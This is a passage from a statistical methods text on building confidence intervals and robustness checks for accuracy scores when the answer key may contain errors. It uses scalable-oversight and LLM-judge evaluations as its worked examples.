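A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would contain its target in 95% of repeated samples. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, pointed out that when data give only a range, the target can be either the true value or the whole range. An interval that contains the whole range must also contain the true value, so an interval designed to contain the range is usually longer than one designed to contain only the true value.

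Suppose the overseer's true accuracy is 70%, the bottom of the range. The interval could miss it by starting above 70% or by ending below 70%. The second mistake is practically impossible, because the estimated upper end would have to be about 20 points, or seven standard errors, too low. The full 5% risk of error can therefore go to the first mistake, which requires a margin of 1.645 standard errors. An interval meant to cover the whole range can miss at either end, so the 5% has to be split between the two ends, which raises the margin to 1.96 standard errors.

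- For the true accuracy: 70% − 1.645 × 2.83% to 90% + 1.645 × 2.83%, or 65.3% to 94.7%.
- For the whole range: 70% − 1.96 × 2.83% to 90% + 1.96 × 2.83%, or 64.5% to 95.5%.

Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, notes that a 90% interval for the range is a 95% interval for the true value. An interval for the true value suits a claim about the overseer, such as "right at least 65% of the time", which these data barely support. An interval for the range suits a researcher who publishes the range for others to combine with their own assumptions about shared mistakes.

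The smaller margin is wrong when the range is very narrow. If at most 0.5% of the key is wrong, the range is 79.5% to 80.5%, and a margin of 1.645 standard errors gives 74.8% to 85.2%. A perfect key would give 74.5% to 85.5%, so admitting a possible error has somehow made the result more precise. The mistake is that with so narrow a range, the interval can miss the true value on both sides. Imbens and Manski replace 1.645 with the number C that solves

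Φ(C + width/standard error) − Φ(−C) = 0.95,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. C falls from 1.96 when the range has no width to 1.645 when it is wide. Here C is about 1.81, and the interval becomes 74.4% to 85.6%. With a 10% ceiling the correction makes no visible difference.

These calculations apply the ceiling to the whole pool of questions. If exactly 10% of the pool's key answers are wrong, a sample of 200 questions will usually include between 12 and 28 wrong ones. If reviewers have instead shown that at most 20 of the experiment's own 200 key answers are wrong, the overseer was right on 140 to 180 questions. The standard error is then 3.2 points at the lower end and 2.1 at the upper end, and the interval for true accuracy runs from 64.7% to 93.5%.

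### When the ceiling comes from an audit

A ceiling estimated from a random audit has its own sampling error, which shrinks only as reviewers check more of the key. Suppose they check 100 answers drawn at random from the pool and find no errors. The 97.5% upper limit on the key error rate is then 1 − 0.025^(1/100), or 3.6%. Extending the resulting range by 1.96 standard errors of the score at each end gives an interval of 70.8% to 89.2%. The risk that the ceiling is too low and the risk that the score is unusually far off are each at most 2.5%, so the total risk is at most 5%.

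Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how much a small audit can cost. They test whether a model's failure rate is below a threshold α, using many responses labelled by a judge model and a few labelled by people. The judge plays the part of a faulty key, and the human labels serve as the audit. The variance in their test has three terms:

α′(1 − α′)/n_J + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀.

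TPR is the share of real failures the judge flags, FPR is the share of good responses it flags, and α′ is the share of all responses it would flag if the failure rate were exactly α. The judge labels n_J responses, and people label n₁ failures and n₀ good responses. Only the first term shrinks as the judge labels more responses.

Suppose α = 25%, the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of good responses, and there are 10,000 judged responses and 100 human labels, of which 25 are failures. The three variance terms are then 0.00002, 0.00023 and 0.00068. The human-labelled sample accounts for 98% of the variance, so judging an unlimited number of responses would reduce the standard error only from 3.03 to 3.00 points. A model would need a true failure rate of about 19% to have an even chance of passing, or about 24% if the judge's error rates were known exactly.

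Reviewers can also spoil an audit by checking the results as they come in and stopping once the interval looks decisive. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 items each and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every item. The intervals contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed to contain the true value at every look, did so in 99.5%, although its final interval was wider on average. Reviewers who fix the size of the audit in advance can use the ordinary interval.

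### When an end is the smallest of several estimates

Adding a margin to each end works when the estimated end varies roughly like a sample average. The paired range for the difference between two protocols does not always meet this condition. With more than two answer options, its upper end includes the smaller of L, the ceiling on key error, and v, the share of questions that only protocol 2 matched. In the invented experiment with a 10% ceiling, both are 10%. A new sample with v at 8% would lower this term to 8%, but one with v at 12% would leave it at 10%. Because chance can lower this term but not raise it, an interval built around the estimate will tend to end too low. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) warns that simple intervals are unlikely to be valid for bounds of this kind.

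Obradović faces the same difficulty with sensitivity and specificity, because the formulas for the ends of their ranges contain several maxima and minima. He uses moment inequalities, which are statements that the average of some quantity is at most zero. He does not study differences between protocols, but the method also works for the invented experiment. Let D be the true difference, d the observed difference and u the share of questions that only protocol 1 matched.

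1. Replace the upper end with a list of simpler limits. D cannot exceed d + 2L, u + L, d + L + (1 − S₁) or u + (1 − S₁). In the example these are 30, 30, 40 and 40 points. The lower end has a similar list.
2. Turn each limit into an average over questions. For the second one, give each question the value D − L − 1 if only protocol 1 matched the key and D − L otherwise. The average must be at most zero.
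3. Pick a candidate value of D and test whether the data contradict any of the inequalities by more than sampling error could explain.
4. Repeat the test over a fine grid of candidates and keep every value that passes.

The values that pass form the confidence set. Assuming the overseer and the key tend to wrongly agree on truly positive cases, Obradović needs six inequalities and one equation for sensitivity and specificity. The equation expresses how the two measures move together. When the key's error rates are only approximately known, the grid also covers them. He uses a test whose coverage holds across a family of possible data distributions at once, because a method that works for each distribution separately can still fail badly for some distribution at any given sample size. His guarantee requires each of the four combinations of verdicts to have some minimum probability, which is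 doubtful for a very accurate overseer scored against a key with very few errors.

An analyst can avoid these methods by choosing one of the limits before seeing the data. The upper limit u + L is valid even when it isn't the smallest. The standard error of u is 2.8 points, so the upper end of the interval is 30 + 4.7 = 34.7 points. At the lower end, the limit d − 2L is −10 points and the next closest is −20, so sampling error is unlikely to change which one applies. The standard error of d is √((u + v − d²)/200), or 3.8 points, so the interval starts at −10 − 6.3 = −16.3 points.

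The estimated lower end of the range can also come out above the upper end, for example when calibrated bounds come from two different models. Stoye's 2007 paper proposes an interval that can be empty in that case, which he treats as a rejection of the assumptions. The 2020 paper argues that such an interval can be very short and look precise when the assumptions are only slightly wrong, so it offers one that is never empty. A surprisingly short interval is a reason to check the assumptions before trusting the result.

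### How few key errors remove significance

A lead can lose its statistical significance long before key errors erase it. McNemar's test, the usual one for two sets of verdicts on the same questions, uses only the questions on which exactly one protocol is right. If protocol 1 alone is right on b questions and protocol 2 alone on c, then

z = (b − c)/√(b + c),

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if z is beyond ±1.96. In the invented experiment, b is 40 and c is 20. In the worst case, each wrong key answer is on a question that only protocol 1 matched, and protocol 2 was right, so correcting it moves one question from b to c.

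| Key answers corrected | b | c | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 2.58 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 38 | 22 | 2.07 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 37 | 23 | 1.81 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 29 | 31 | −0.26 | 0.80 |
| 18 | 22 | 38 | −2.07 | 0.039 |

Three wrong key answers, or 1.5% of the key, are enough to remove significance. Ten would eliminate the lead and 11 would put protocol 2 ahead, but it would take 18 to make protocol 2's lead significant. An exact version of the test, which doesn't rely on the normal approximation, gives p = 0.052 after two corrections, so under that test two wrong answers are enough to remove significance.

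A researcher who doesn't have the individual verdicts can estimate this tipping point as (d − 1.96 × standard error)/2. For the invented experiment this gives (10 − 7.5)/2, or about 1.3% of the key, which is between two and three questions. The result therefore loses significance at the third error, as in the table.

A key with MMLU's estimated fault rate of 6.5% would have about 13 faulty answers in 200, far more than the three that would remove significance in the worst case. That case is unlikely, but if the protocols' key gains differed by 0.5 instead of 2, about ten wrong answers would still remove significance. If the 92 participants in the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues were independent, three wrong keys would make the result non-significant and eight would reverse it.

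### Flipping labels at random

Researchers often test robustness by flipping some labels at random and repeating the analysis. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of harmful requests and cultural taboos in ten countries. GPT-5.2 had labelled the models' responses, and it agreed with human annotators on 82.9% of the harmful-request cases and 87.6% of the cultural ones. In 1,000 simulations, the researchers flipped labels at rates based on the observed disagreement, and also at higher rates. The model rankings stayed close to the original, with average rank correlations between 0.933 and 0.975. They note that these results "do not rule out systematic bias".

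That caveat matters because random flips rarely change an order. Flips at a rate of 17.1% in both directions would pull every model's score towards 50% and multiply the gap between any two models by about 1 − 2 × 0.171, or 0.66. Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful responses to 50.0% of the attack prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 43.4%. Their gap of 6.6 points would shrink to about 4.3, and with 4,500 prompts per model the random variation is too small to reverse it. But if the judge had wrongly marked 7% of Gemini 3 Flash's responses as harmful and made no mistakes about Gemini 3.1 Pro, the true order would be reversed.

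The invented experiment shows the same contrast between random and worst-case key errors. If each question has two options and each simulation flips 20 of the 200 key answers at random, protocol 1's lead falls from ten points to eight on average and disappears in fewer than one simulation in a thousand. With the same 10% of key error, the worst-case range for the lead is −10 to +30 points.

Random flipping spreads the errors evenly over all questions, so protocol 1 matches about 80% of the flipped answers and protocol 2 about 70%. The method therefore assumes a difference in key gain of about 0.2. It also adds new errors to a key that already contains some, instead of correcting the old ones. If the existing errors are independent of the overseers' mistakes, correcting them would raise the lead to 12.5 points, but random flipping lowers it to eight. The simulation can show that a result holds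 up when random errors are added, but a researcher who suspects systematic errors needs to calculate the worst case or audit the key.

### Putting a distribution on the error rate

Probabilistic bias analysis, which epidemiologists use for measurement errors, falls between the worst case and random flipping. *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications*, which re-examined studies of two pesticides, describes the procedure. The analyst gives each unknown error rate a probability distribution, draws a value from each, uses those values to correct the data, and recalculates the result. After many repetitions, the median result is the estimate, and the middle 95% of results form a "simulation interval".

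Suppose an overseer scores 80%, and the analyst treats every key error rate e from zero to 10% as equally likely, and every key gain g from −1 to 1. Each draw of e and g gives an accuracy of 80% − e·g, and the simulation interval is 73% to 87%. Adding the sampling error from 200 questions widens it to about 71% to 89%, which is still much narrower than the confidence interval of 65.3% to 94.7%.

The narrowing comes entirely from the chosen distributions, which rarely produce both a high error rate and a key gain near −1 or 1. If the analyst expects overseers to repeat the key's mistakes and draws g between zero and 1 instead, the interval before sampling error shifts to about 72% to 80%. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* explains that researchers cannot estimate these values from the observed data, so they must set them in advance, usually from outside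 evidence such as validation studies. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* adds that the results have an approximately Bayesian interpretation only under certain conditions, one of which is that the analysis also includes random uncertainty.

*The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a validation study of software that looks for strokes on head scans, reports both fixed scenarios and a probabilistic analysis of errors in its reference, the consensus of radiologists. The fixed scenarios set the reference's sensitivity at 95%, 97% or 99% and its specificity at 97%, 99% or 99.9%. For the probabilistic analysis, the researchers drew 50,000 pairs of values from distributions centered on 92% for sensitivity and 98% for specificity. They discarded draws that implied negative counts and reported the share they kept, which helps readers judge whether the assumed rates fit the data. However,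 the draws have a lower average sensitivity than any fixed scenario, so the two analyses test different assumptions. Both also assume that errors in the reference are unrelated to errors in the software.

Oversight researchers could use this method after a random audit, when they have evidence about both e and g. Without an audit, the simulation interval mainly reflects the analyst's opinion, so it should appear beside the worst-case range.

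### Several verdicts on one question

The 953 human verdicts that Khan and colleagues collected depend on only 47 key answers, and a wrong key answer affects every verdict on the question it belongs to. Verdicts on the same question also share its difficulty, since a misleading question can fool most of the people who see it.

Treating such verdicts as independent makes the standard error too small. The remedy is a clustered standard error, in which verdicts that share a question form a cluster. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for clusters of related questions, and it works equally well for verdicts:

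clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)).

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of verdicts, s_i is 1 if verdict i matches the key and 0 otherwise, and s̄ is the average of the s_i. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different verdicts in the same cluster. If verdicts on the same question tend to agree or disagree with the key together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

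*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the clustered standard error as a "sliding scale". If verdicts within a cluster are unrelated, it equals the ordinary standard error, and if they are always the same, each cluster counts as a single observation. Suppose four overseers judge each of 50 questions, giving 200 verdicts and a score of 80%. If the four always agree, the standard error doubles from 2.8 to 5.7 points. With a 10% ceiling on key error, the interval for true accuracy widens from 65.3–94.7% to 60.7–99.3%. The range of 70% to 90% inside that interval stays the same because clustering affects only the sampling margin.

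The right cluster may be larger than a question, because questions about one story share its difficulties and questions written by one author may share a misconception. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 programming tasks, ten from each of 40 software repositories. When they treated the tasks as independent, they wrongly declared at least one system better than another in 18.8% of simulations. When they clustered the tasks by repository and corrected for the number of comparisons, this rate fell to 3.5%.

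### Ranking several protocols

Ranking several protocols creates more chances for error, because one mistaken comparison can misplace several of them. Ameur and colleagues suggest reporting a rank set for each system, meaning all the ranks consistent with the data. Given a range for each system's true accuracy, a system's best possible rank is one plus the number of systems whose entire range is above its own. Its worst possible rank is the total number of systems minus the number whose entire range is below its own.

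An invented comparison of four protocols, with at most 6% key error, shows how this works.

| Protocol | Score | Range of true accuracy | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 84% to 96% | 1 or 2 |
| B | 80% | 74% to 86% | 1 to 3 |
| C | 70% | 64% to 76% | 2 or 3 |
| D | 55% | 49% to 61% | 4 |

The data establish that A is better than C and that D is the worst, but not how B compares with A or C. To include sampling error, the analyst first widens the four ranges so that, with 95% probability, they all contain their true accuracies simultaneously. The rank sets computed from these wider ranges then contain all the true ranks with at least 95% probability.

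Ranking the protocols by score would ignore these gaps. With a common ceiling, each score is the midpoint of its range, unless the range reaches 0% or 100%. Ameur and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the midpoints were off by 2.5 points in alternating directions, and ranking by midpoint never recovered the full true order. The rank sets contained every true rank in all 1,000 simulations. This perfect coverage also suggests that the sets were wider than necessary.

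When the protocols answer the same questions, an analyst can make the rank sets less cautious by testing each difference directly. This reduces the allowance for sampling error but not the allowance for key error, since a lead still has to exceed twice the ceiling. In the invented experiment, the standard error of the difference is 3.8 points, whereas widening two separate ranges uses the sum of both standard errors (2.8 and 3.2 points), which is 6.1 points when calculated from the unrounded values.
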